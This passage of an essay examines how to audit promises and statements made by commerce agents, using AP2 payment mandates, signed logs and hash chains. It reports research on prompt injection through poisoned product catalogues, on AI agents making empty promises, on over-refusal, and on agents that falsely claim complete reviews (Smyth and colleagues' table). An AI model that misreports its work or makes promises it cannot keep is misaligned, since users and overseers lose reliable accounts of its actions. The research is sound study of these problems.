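A closed Payment Mandate comes closer. It contains most parts of the buyer's commitment to pay, including a payer, a payee, an amount and, optionally, a date. But it has no status, and AP2 doesn't record what the buyer owes if the payment fails. If the bank declines the card, a signed receipt reports an error, but the mandates don't show whether the buyer still owes €4,000. It therefore makes more sense to treat the Payment Mandate as a way to discharge a commitment recorded elsewhere.

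AP2's clearest promise is in the checkout, where the merchant must sign the cart, "signaling that they will fulfill this cart", according to the overview in AP2's documentation. Expressed as a commitment, the supplier owes the buyer the sensors if the buyer authorises the order and pays. But AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to whichever commerce protocol the two sides use. The documentation's sample checkout lists a pair of shoes, a price, "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns", with no delivery date. Our supplier could add a delivery-date field for day 7, but none of AP2's checks would use it. Singh's early commitments had the same gap in handling deadlines.

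The buyer needs the supplier's signature as evidence of the promise. AP2's specification has verification rules for merchants, credential providers and payment processors, but none that requires the buyer's agent to check the signature on the checkout. A careful buyer would still check it before paying.

A signed mandate may also leave unclear who made the promise. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes marketplaces where the buyer approves a mandate that names the marketplace, while a smaller merchant selling through it sets the price and ships the goods. A commitment record would have to name one of them as the debtor.

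AP2 is stricter about what an agent orders than about what arrives. The checkout must contain exactly the 200 sensors in the open mandate, and the agent can't split them across several checkouts. If the supplier has only 150, the agent can't buy those and the other 50 elsewhere without asking the manager for new mandates. But if the supplier accepts an order for 200 and delivers 180, the mandates and receipts will still pass every check.

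### When the agent misreads the request

Version 0.1 of AP2 put a description of the user's wishes inside the mandate. The sample in AP2's extension reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Version 0.2's schemas have no such field. The agent turns the request into constraints, and AP2 does not specify how. Free text remains in product titles, shipping policies and error descriptions, and the request stays in the user's conversation with the agent. Dropping the description made mandates easier to check, but an auditor who has only the mandates can no longer compare the typed fields with what the user asked for.

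Suppose the manager wants sensors for a cold store kept at −20 °C, and the agent picks a model that works only above freezing. The product code exists, the supplier is on the list and the price is right. The agent has to repeat back what it believes it should buy, so the manager could catch the mistake on the trusted surface. But a manager who sees "HS-20, quantity 200" may well approve it, and every signature will then be valid. A supplier that isn't sure what the buyer needs can send the purchase back to the user for confirmation, but it has little reason to do so when the order contains an exact product code.

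Other requests don't fit the available fields. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. AP2 has a constraint for the price but none for "near the main stage". The agent would have to list specific acceptable tickets, or someone would have to define a new constraint and a method for evaluating it. Any merchant that didn't recognise the new constraint would have to treat it as failed.

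An attacker can also cause a misreading. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, assuming no additional defences. They built working attacks that covered all eight. In one, an attacker poisons information, such as a product catalogue, that an agent reads before anyone signs. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the manipulated agent requests a valid signature on the wrong purchase.

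The typed limits still help because the payment companies should refuse to pay more than €4,000 or to pay an unlisted supplier, however badly the agent misunderstands the request. But the cap applies to each purchase separately. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection, but credential providers may refuse overlapping mandates and don't have to. An attacker who also got past the code guarding the agent's key might therefore be able to buy the sensors twice.

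### What the signatures prove

The supplier's signature on the checkout proves that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly those fields. On day 8 the supplier can't plausibly claim that the price was €4,200 or that the order was for 180 sensors. The signature is much better evidence than two private logs that either side could have edited.

A signature alone does not link a key to a person or company. AP2 offers two methods for the manager's approval. In the first, an outside issuer gives the manager a digital credential, and the merchant trusts the issuer to ensure that nothing is signed without the manager's consent. In the second, the company that provides the buyer's agent signs with its own key after the manager approves, so a mandate "signed by the user" is actually the provider's statement that the user approved it. If the manager denies this, the auditor has to decide whether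 to trust the provider, whose own agent may have caused the problem.

Consent also depends on the trusted surface displaying the fields accurately. In the unsupervised purchase, the manager consented only to the limits. The agent's signature shows only that the agent chose the particular order.

None of these signatures shows that a statement is true. If the checkout describes the sensors as rated to −20 °C, the supplier's signature proves only that the supplier made the claim. A supplier can also sign an order for 200 sensors without having any in stock. The manager's approval doesn't prove that the manager understood what "HS-20" meant.

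Software can also accept the wrong thing even when all the signatures are valid. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled four payment protocols in Tamarin, a tool that searches for sequences of permitted steps that break a stated rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2, and reproduced two of the ten in its software library:

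- The library compares merchants' ID numbers only if both merchants have one. Otherwise it compares names and websites. When Jiang and colleagues left the ID blank in a mandate, a different merchant with the same name and website passed the check. The schema requires an ID, but the documentation's own examples of allowed merchants leave it out.
- The library can check that a Payment Mandate belongs to a particular final checkout, but only if the calling software supplies the expected hash. Without it, the library accepted a mandate for a different checkout.

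Jiang and colleagues note that other parts of a real payment system might catch the first error. Both errors are easy to fix, and they involve the fields an auditor would need to determine who owed what for which order.

### Other commerce standards

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers more of the purchase than AP2 and uses AP2's mandates for authorisation. UCP (2026) requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout response, including the merchant's signature. The signature from the buyer's side therefore covers the merchant's signature, and one stored object shows that both sides accepted the same terms.

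The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, is unrelated to IBM's ACP despite sharing its initials. Its *Changelog* (2025) dates the first release to 29 September 2025, with separate specifications for checkout and delegated payment. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the merchant keeps the authoritative version of the order, and the agent pays with an expiring token limited to one merchant, checkout session, amount and currency. The token restricts spending much as a closed Payment Mandate does. But signatures on the agent's requests are optional, so in a dispute the buyer may depend on records that the merchant controls.

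AP2 has little track record so far. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they had to build their own test system. AP2 also leaves it to others to decide how to resolve disputes and how long to keep evidence. Another protocol, x402, attaches payments to ordinary web requests. Jiang and colleagues cite a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period. We can learn little from that total about orders like this one, since x402 is mainly used to sell online resources that a server can deliver immediately.

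Even immediate delivery can fail after payment. Jiang and colleagues tested the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, with a server that accepted a payment and then failed to deliver. A client that tried again paid twice. They propose that the server create a lasting record, as soon as it accepts the payment, that the client is entitled to delivery. That record is very close to an active commitment, with the server as debtor and the client as creditor.

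## Checking whether a promise was possible and kept

On day 8 the auditor has the signed offer, the commitment record and a log of what has happened since. Software can do much of the work of checking whether the buyer paid in time, whether 200 sensors arrived by the end of day 7, and whether anyone with the authority to release the supplier did so. It is harder to find out whether the supplier could ever have kept its promise, and whether it meant to.

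### The audit as an algorithm

The audit runs three tests on the log. Each test returns YES if the log shows that an event happened in time, NO if the log shows that it didn't, NOT_YET if there is still time, and UNKNOWN otherwise.

```
audit(record, log, today):
    condition = test(log, today, record.condition)      # €4,000 paid by day 2
    outcome   = test(log, today, record.outcome)        # 200 sensors by day 7
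    release   = test(log, today, valid release)         # by someone in may_release

    if outcome == YES:                        return KEPT
    if condition == NO or release == YES:     return NOTHING_OWED
    if outcome == NOT_YET:                    return PENDING
    if condition == YES and outcome == NO
                        and release == NO:    return BROKEN
    return UNDECIDABLE
```

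The delivery check comes first because a supplier that delivered all 200 sensors has kept its promise, even if nobody can find the payment records. A supplier that never received the money had nothing to deliver, so NOTHING_OWED doesn't mean the supplier did anything right or wrong.

Establishing NO takes more evidence than establishing YES. One bank receipt can prove that a payment arrived, but to prove that it never arrived, the auditor needs a list of payments that is complete for the period. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same principle to companies' claims about their agents. In an invented example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent sends one such email, and the server that stores approvals has none for it. If the server's log is complete for the period, the missing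 approval contradicts the firm's claim. Another email falls within an hour of the log that the firm lost in a storage migration, so a missing approval proves nothing and the verdict is "undecidable".

Software that monitors business processes also needs something like PENDING. *What Can Database Query Processing Do for Instance-Spanning Constraints?* (2022) separates cases that have permanently broken a rule from those that a later event could still fix. It also separates cases that have permanently satisfied a rule from those that a later event could still break. A promise to deliver by day 7 can become KEPT early but BROKEN only at the deadline. A promise to hold a price for a week can become BROKEN early but KEPT only at the end, so its test would have to return NOT_YET until the week is over.

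### The missing 20 sensors

In the sensor order, €4,000 arrived on day 1, so the condition is YES. The message telling the supplier to drop the order came from an agent that isn't on the may_release list, so the release is NO. Only 180 sensors arrived by the deadline, so the outcome is NO and the verdict is BROKEN. Slightly different evidence can change the verdict:

| What the auditor finds on day 8 | Condition | Outcome | Verdict |
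|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies' logs show 180 sensors received | YES | NO | BROKEN |
| The same, but the payment records are missing | UNKNOWN | NO | UNDECIDABLE |
| "Delivered" has no definition, and the supplier gave all 200 to a carrier on day 6 | YES | UNKNOWN | UNDECIDABLE |
| Only the supplier reports deliveries, and it reports 200 | YES | UNKNOWN | UNDECIDABLE |
| Only the supplier reports deliveries, and it reports 180 | YES | NO | BROKEN |

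The commitment record lists a "delivery" event as the outcome but doesn't define delivery. Suppose the carrier left a box of 20 in its depot until day 9. The supplier kept its promise if delivery means handing the goods to a carrier, but broke it if delivery means arrival at the buyer's warehouse. Human traders avoid this problem with standard delivery terms, and a typed record could include a field for them.

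In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) put a completion criterion into every commitment between their agents. The delegating agent must check the evidence against this criterion before it discharges the commitment. On a benchmark of tasks with deliberate failures, the full system scored 72.8, compared with 56.6 without the commitment life cycle. But their agents all worked towards one goal, whereas a buyer that checks its own supplier's work might reject good work to avoid paying for it.

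If only the supplier reports deliveries, a report of 200 isn't enough for KEPT unless the companies agreed to accept the supplier's count. Making the log hard to alter doesn't solve this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a company that runs its own log may be able to show that nobody has tampered with it, but that outsiders still have to trust the company. A report of 180 is more believable, because the supplier gains nothing by understating its deliveries. So a log kept only by the debtor is better evidence of a broken promise than of a kept one. The carrier's records would help in both cases, though carriers usually count boxes rather than sensors.

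### What the log needs

The log needs signed messages, so that the auditor knows who sent each one.

Checking whether a promise was kept also requires times that both sides accept. If a truck arrives close to midnight on day 7, the verdict may depend on whose clock counts or which time zone the deadline uses. An agent could also write an entry on day 9 and date it day 7.

Finally, the log needs tamper evidence, meaning that any later change to it leaves a visible trace. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that starts from a fixed word. For part of the sensor order it would look like this:

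```
h1 = hash("GENESIS" + "day 1: 4000 EUR received")
h2 = hash(h1 + "day 3: release attempted, no effect")
h3 = hash(h2 + "day 7: 180 sensors received")
```

If someone changes 4000 to 3000, the first entry no longer produces h1, and checking software reports the mismatch. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle also breaks the chain.

But whoever keeps the log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, which produces another valid chain. Someone else therefore has to hold a recent hash to detect the change. For this order, each company could send the other its latest hash every evening.

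In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) instead publish a hash on a public blockchain at regular intervals. In their tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of the log, and every attempt to show different people different versions of it, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend the blockchain mainly for companies that haven't agreed in advance on a service they both trust.

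The published hash is also dated externally, so the supplier can't write an entry on day 9 and pass it off as part of the log it published on day 7. The supplier could still write a false entry on day 7. A2A provides none of this itself. Kang and Diponegoro note that even its Traceability extension doesn't define a tamper-evident log.

### Events missing from the log

A hash chain can't show that an entry was never written. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system protects the events that reach it, and they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. Zhao suggests comparing the agent's log with an independent record that every action of the relevant kind must pass through, such as a mail gateway that handles all outgoing email. The comparison has to catch both actions missing from the agent's log and log entries for actions that never happened. For the sensor order, the bank has a record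 of the payment and the carrier has a record of the boxes.

Conversations are harder to capture because they don't have to pass through any one place. The two agents might also exchange emails or use another protocol, and their human colleagues might phone each other. If the purchasing manager phones the supplier on day 5 and says that 180 sensors will be enough, the log will still lead to a verdict of BROKEN, even though the supplier has done what the buyer wanted. The supplier's agent might also promise a refund by email to win the order. If that promise never enters the record, the supplier can break it without affecting any verdict. Comparing the companies' logs won't reveal a conversation that both want to hide, such as one about fixing prices.

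The companies can avoid part of the problem by agreeing to recognize only changes entered in the shared record. Many human contracts have a similar clause. The release test then gives NO whenever the record contains no release, and the auditor can ignore phone calls. But a supplier that relied on a release actually given by phone would be in breach.

An auditor could also give a conditional verdict. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. A verdict of "kept, if the manager made that phone call" is more useful than "undecidable", because both companies then know what evidence to look for.

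### Promises an agent cannot carry out

The audit described so far has to wait for the deadline, but an auditor can sometimes tell that an agent can't keep a promise as soon as the agent makes it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues study chatbots that say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they won't run again until the user writes. The creditor in their study is always a human user, not another agent.

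Under their feasibility rule, an agent can keep a promise about the future only if some sequence of actions open to it would produce the promised result at the right time. To apply the rule, a checker needs a list of the agent's tools and answers to four questions:

- Can the agent act after its current turn ends?
- Can it schedule actions for later?
- Does it remember earlier conversations?
- Can it assign work to other people?

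A promise is empty when the agent has no way to keep it, which can happen in three ways. The agent may lack the ability, as when it promises an email but has no email tool. It may be unable to act at the promised time. Or it may promise that someone else will act, such as a colleague who will call back, without being able to ask them. If a suitable tool exists, the agent must also call it in the same turn. A promised reminder, for example, won't arrive unless it is scheduled.

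Tang and colleagues put 293 requests to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The requests included reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time. They counted a reply as a failure if it contained an empty promise, a promise without the necessary tool call, or a claim to have done something the agent hadn't done. These are the results when the instructions didn't mention what the agent could do between messages:

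| Tools available | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory instead of a scheduler | 28.8% |
| The same, plus support tickets instead of a scheduler | 23.7% |

Without tools, the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It usually told users it couldn't do what they asked. It also graded its own replies, so its figure deserves more caution than the others.

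The 45.9% probably overstates how often users would meet this problem. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of the requests from templates, and failures were most common on those. Without tools, a general assistant and a support agent failed, on average, in 26.2% of replies to voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of replies to customer-support requests.

They also tested three fixes. One adds a few sentences to the instructions about what the agent can do between messages. Another tells the agent to call the right tool or admit it can't help. The last runs a checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. Each fix can cause over-refusal, where an agent declines a request it could have carried out. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

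| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell the agent what to do | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best here, though it raised over-refusals by 5.0 points for agents with a memory tool. It also only removes the promise of a reminder from the model's reply, without creating the reminder.

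To test the checker, two people labelled 300 replies by hand. The checker's overall label matched theirs 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.94. The checker caught 92% of the failures they identified, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. It tended to misclassify polite refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises. Discounting these false alarms, Tang and colleagues calculate that the open-weight models would still have failed in at least 31.5% of replies without tools.

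A supplier could run a similar check before its agent sends an offer. If the agent has no access to the warehouse system and can't ask anyone who does, it can't arrange a delivery. The check is less conclusive when the promise depends on physical goods, because a supplier with 40 sensors in stock could still buy 160 more by day 7. The requirement for an immediate tool call is easier to apply here, because an auditor with access to the supplier's systems could check whether its agent reserved the stock on day 0.

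### Broken promises and lies

The verdict BROKEN doesn't show that the supplier lied on day 0, because the 20 sensors could be missing for several reasons.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | the carrier lost a box | a dispatch note for 200 and a report from the carrier |
| Changed circumstances | a parts maker stopped shipping on day 4 | the parts maker's notice, and other late orders that week |
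| Bad planning | the agent counted 20 sensors that it had already sold | two reservations for the same stock |
| Change of mind | the supplier sold 20 to a higher bidder on day 5 | an invoice to the other buyer |
| Insincere promise | the supplier never meant to send more than 180 | perhaps a reservation for only 180 on day 0 |

Even a reservation for 180 could be a typing error. The supplier also holds most of this evidence in its own systems, so the buyer may need a court or a contract clause to get it.

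Software might be able to detect, before the deadline passes, that a debtor has given up on a promise. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) presents a method that checks whether the debtor's sequence of actions still fits a plan for achieving the promised outcome. But a buyer rarely sees enough of a supplier's actions to make this check, and an agent that abandons a promise may have been sincere when it made it.

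An experiment with language models shows that a promise can be broken without having been insincere. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six simple games, such as deciding how many fish to take from a shared lake. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues call every such departure a lie, but they wrote the announcements. The models had never promised anything, so the experiment tests whether they keep promises made in their name. When they departed from an announcement, most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

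The experiment does suggest a better way to look for patterns. Shi and colleagues measured how often a model departed from its announcement, both overall and when it could gain by doing so, because two models with the same overall rate can behave very differently. An auditor with many commitment records could do something similar. Suppose a supplier has missed 10 deadlines out of 100, and the market price rose after half of all its deals. If its failures had nothing to do with price, about five of the ten should follow a price rise, and the chance of nine or more doing so would be about 1% (11 in 1,024).

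A pattern like that would make ten unrelated accidents hard to believe, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty. Prices often rise because of shortages, which also delay honest suppliers, so the auditor would want to check whether other suppliers were late in those weeks. Even if they weren't, the pattern would show only that this supplier breaks promises when doing so is profitable, not that it intends to break them when it makes them. It would be better evidence of insincerity if a supplier kept offering seven-day delivery after missing that deadline on its last 20 orders, or promised the same stock to several buyers at once.

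### Reputation, deposits and liability

A verdict affects behaviour only if it has consequences. Publishing it, for example, lets other buyers avoid unreliable suppliers. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for this kind of information: one for identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. It left others to turn the feedback into scores.

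The feedback collected so far isn't reliable enough. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all activity in the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with no proof of payment and no link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
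| Reviewers flagged for sharing a source of funds | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row could include some innocent reviewers who happened to get their first funds from the same place, which would make the third row too high as well. The first and last rows don't depend on which reviewers were flagged. Any address can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and operators, and the rating can be any number. The same field contains scores out of 100, delays, and revenues in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

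Verdicts on commitments would make better feedback because "kept" and "broken" mean the same thing for every supplier, and each verdict refers to a particular paid order. Xiong and colleagues recommend both typed values and proof of a real interaction. But a supplier could still set up fake buyers, place orders with itself and keep every promise. It could also abandon a bad record by registering under a new name. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest tying each agent to a person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner.

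The registry for independent checks would be the best place to record audit verdicts, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on a live blockchain. Another marketplace, Agentverse, shows star ratings but cannot enforce service guarantees, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

Deposits can work even if future buyers never read a rating. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until someone has verified the delivery. For riskier jobs, the agent's provider may also have to put up collateral, and an underwriter covers the buyer's losses for a fee. A signed agreement sets the acceptance criteria and the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes. The paper compares this arrangement with the performance bonds that building contractors provide.

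The size of the deposit depends on how often audits reach a verdict. Suppose the supplier could earn an extra €600 by selling the sensors to someone else, and an audit would return BROKEN three times out of four. The deposit would have to be at least €800 to remove the temptation, since three quarters of €800 is €600. If half of all audits ended in UNDECIDABLE, it would have to be €1,200. Even an honest supplier that misses 4% of its deadlines by accident would lose an average of €24 per order with the €800 deposit, and would probably add that to its prices.

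An auditor can answer UNDECIDABLE, but whoever holds the deposit eventually has to pay someone. The contract therefore needs a default, such as returning the money to the buyer unless the supplier can prove delivery. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that a program on a blockchain release the money after checking a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. That could work for a computation, but a cryptographic proof can't show that a box contains 20 sensors.

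*The Agent Economy* also argues that legal remedies fail because nobody can sue an agent or make it testify. That matters less if the agent acts for a company, because the buyer can sue the company. In many legal systems, a buyer can claim compensation for a broken contract without proving that the seller lied or was careless, although contracts often excuse events such as floods. BROKEN may therefore be enough for a refund. An accusation of dishonesty needs the further evidence described above, and it would be unfair for a public registry to label every late supplier a liar, because some are late through bad luck.

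### Agents that avoid promising

One objection to penalties is that agents will respond by promising less. If a missed deadline costs €800, a supplier's agent has good reason to leave the deadline field empty and write "we'd normally expect to ship these within about a week" instead. The buyer would then have no more protection than before, and might have less if the supplier used to give firm dates.

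*Empty Commitments* provides some indirect evidence for this. When Tang and colleagues told models never to promise an action they hadn't scheduled, over-refusals rose by 8.8 points, as the models started declining reminders they could have set. The models were small and faced an instruction rather than a penalty, so a capable agent negotiating a sale might behave differently. But a capable agent could also be better at working out when a vague answer is to its advantage.

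Typed records make a missing commitment visible. In free text, a buyer's agent could easily mistake "we'd normally expect" for a promise. With typed messages, the buyer's software can check on day 0, before any money moves, whether the supplier has sent an offer with a delivery date. If there is no date, the buyer can ask for one, offer less money, or go to another supplier. A supplier that gives firm dates and keeps them gains an advantage over one that won't commit.

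This seems right where buyers have a choice, but it helps much less if there is only one supplier or if every supplier refuses to commit. Agents can also be vague inside the typed fields, with a quantity of "up to 200", a condition such as "subject to availability", or a deadline on day 60. A schema can forbid the first two, but a late deadline is valid, so a supplier that always promises day 60 and delivers on day 10 will have a flawless record.

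Some vagueness is also honest, and a supplier that doesn't know when its parts will arrive should be able to say so. Forcing it to name a date would only produce more empty promises. It could instead commit to less, such as 150 sensors by day 7 and the other 50 by day 14.

To discourage excessive caution, a registry could publish not only the share of promises each supplier kept, but also how often the supplier declined to give a firm date and how its promised dates compared with those of its competitors. Tang and colleagues similarly always report a model's failure rate with its over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. To publish these figures, the registry would also have to record requests that never led to an order, which many buyers would prefer to keep private.

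## Checking whether a statement was true and sincere

On day 0, before the buyer's agent ordered anything, the supplier's agent reported that it had 200 sensors in stock. The supplier's agent wasn't promising to do anything, so there is no deadline at which to check whether it was honest. Singh found a way to treat assertions as commitments, even though reporting existing stock doesn't seem to oblige an agent to bring anything about, as a commitment does. Philosophers who study argument had done something similar decades earlier.

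### Three claims in every message

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, borrows an idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Anyone who tells you something also claims, usually without saying so, that it is true, that they are sincere in saying it, and that they are justified in saying it. Singh calls these the objective, subjective and practical claims, and turns each into a commitment. For the stock report they would be:

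```
objective:    C(supplier, buyer, 200 sensors are in stock)
subjective:   C(supplier, buyer, the supplier believes that 200 are in stock)
practical:    C(supplier, G, whenever the supplier reports this, it is true)
```

G is again the context group, here the marketplace. The supplier keeps or breaks the objective commitment when it speaks, and cannot change that later.

Singh explains the practical claim to mean that the speaker has reason to know what it says. The formula is stronger, because it covers every situation that resembles one in which the supplier makes the report. The supplier is in effect vouching for the reliability of its stock reports. Under a literal reading of the formula, a single false report breaks the commitment, so a usable standard would have to allow some rate of error. But a buyer can measure reliability by comparing a supplier's past reports with what its warehouse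 actually held.

The subjective commitment mentions belief but avoids FIPA's mistake, because it treats a lack of belief differently. An agent that doesn't believe its report is misusing *inform* under FIPA's definition, whereas under Singh's it has made a valid report but broken a commitment to the buyer. Singh accepts that the buyer usually couldn't tell. Agents in open environments "cannot safely determine" whether another agent is sincere, although a speaker may give itself away by making contradictory statements at about the same time. The commitment becomes useful if evidence turns up later. If a court obtains internal emails showing that the supplier knew about a shortage, the supplier can't argue that it vouched only for the number and not for its own good faith.

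### Defending a claim

Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) gave each person in a dialogue a "commitment store", a public list of the statements that person has accepted. Asserting a statement adds it to the list, and retracting it removes it. People don't have to believe what is on their list. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed this idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), where someone who asserts a claim to persuade the other side must defend it if challenged, but someone who only concedes a point does not have to.

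Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* calls the two kinds of commitment dialectical and practical. An agent with a dialectical commitment has taken a position on a supposed fact, perhaps only for the sake of argument. The stock report creates a dialectical commitment. A practical commitment is the kind in the commitment records, such as the supplier's promise to deliver. ("Practical" has a different meaning here than it did above.)

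The buyer's agent could then answer the stock report with a message labelled "challenge". The supplier's agent would have to give grounds, such as an extract from the warehouse database, or retract the report. Software could keep both stores and list every claim that the supplier had neither defended nor withdrawn. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, propose a language along these lines, with one layer for commitments and another for reasoning with arguments. They think earlier social semantics, as well as FIPA's, were neither verifiable nor flexible enough for agents built by different programmers.

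The main attraction of this approach is that an auditor can check whether an agent defended a claim without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs. Its weakness is that a claim can be defended well and still be false. A supplier with a forged stock record can answer every challenge, and an honest supplier with poor records may have to retract a true claim. Philosophers disagree about whether commitment is what makes an utterance an assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion calls its nature a matter of much controversy. Protocol designers don't need to settle that, since they can stipulate what a message labelled "inform" commits the sender to.

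### Four ways to mislead a buyer

False, insincere and misleading statements can all lead the buyer to place the same bad order. Here are four things the supplier's agent might do, each compared with Singh's three claims.

| Case | What the supplier's agent does | True? | Sincere? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale figure | reports 200 in stock from an old file, when the warehouse holds 40 | no | yes | doubtful |
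| Lucky lie | reports 200 although its file shows 40, unaware that a delivery has just raised the stock to 200 | yes | no | no |
| Half-truth | reports 200 in stock, leaving out that 160 belong to other customers' orders | yes | yes | yes |
| Silence | doesn't mention a carrier's notice that deliveries are running five days late | no claim | no claim | no claim |

A typed record is most useful when the supplier has reported a stale figure. It fixes the item, the quantity and the time of the report, so the supplier can't later say that it meant a different product or next week's stock. The auditor still needs outside evidence of what the warehouse held on day 0. Stock has come and gone since then, so an auditor who counts it on day 8 has to work backwards through the receipts and dispatches. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the report was sincere without the supplier's own logs, because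 only they show which file its agent opened and what was in it.

The lucky lie was true, so a registry that scored suppliers on accuracy would give this one credit for it. To expose the lie, an auditor would need the result of the agent's last stock query or a contradictory statement to somebody else, such as telling another buyer that morning that only 40 were left. Each buyer sees only its own conversation, so someone would have to collect both. The lie did no harm this time, but a buyer would presumably want to know that the agent says whatever wins the order.

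The half-truth breaks none of Singh's commitments, which seems to be a gap in the theory, since many human sales techniques depend on half-truths. A schema can help prevent them by requiring specific information. If it has a field for "unreserved quantity", the supplier has to report 40 or say something false, and the auditor could prove the falsehood from the supplier's list of reservations. But the people who write schemas can prevent only the omissions they think of. The 200 sensors might be unreserved but discontinued, or in a warehouse three weeks away. The auditor may be able to show what the statement left out but will rarely find out why, since an agent that gives the total stock may simply have answered the question it was asked.

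Silence leaves no message to audit. It becomes checkable only if the supplier had agreed to speak, for example through this commitment:

```
C(supplier, buyer, the supplier learns of a likely delay, the buyer hears of it within a day)
```

Silence about the carrier's notice is then a broken promise, and the auditor can treat it like any other. The auditor needs to know when the supplier learned of the delay, which the carrier's copy of the notice would show. Requiring a "known delays" field in every offer would have a similar effect, because a supplier that knew of the delay and wrote "none" would be making a false statement. But either rule may produce too many warnings. A supplier that risks a penalty for every unreported delay will report all of them, and the buyer's agent may start ignoring them.

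### Agents' reports on their own work

Whether a statement about stock is true depends on what is in the warehouse, which the protocol has no record of. An agent's statements about its own actions should be easier to check, because software can log each tool call as the agent makes it. Examples are A2A's COMPLETED state and the summary a coding agent writes when it finishes a job.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and to say how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the models' context windows, and the instructions did not encourage lying. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs.

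The tool log showed which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if a single line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language model compared the list of covered files with the agent's final report and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed the review was complete.

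| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Counting only false claims can be misleading. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of the twelve models by that measure, at 10%, but its rate rises to 76%, worse than Opus 5's, when reports that didn't mention the gap are also counted.

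The false claims mattered to the user. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users at least knew to look further.

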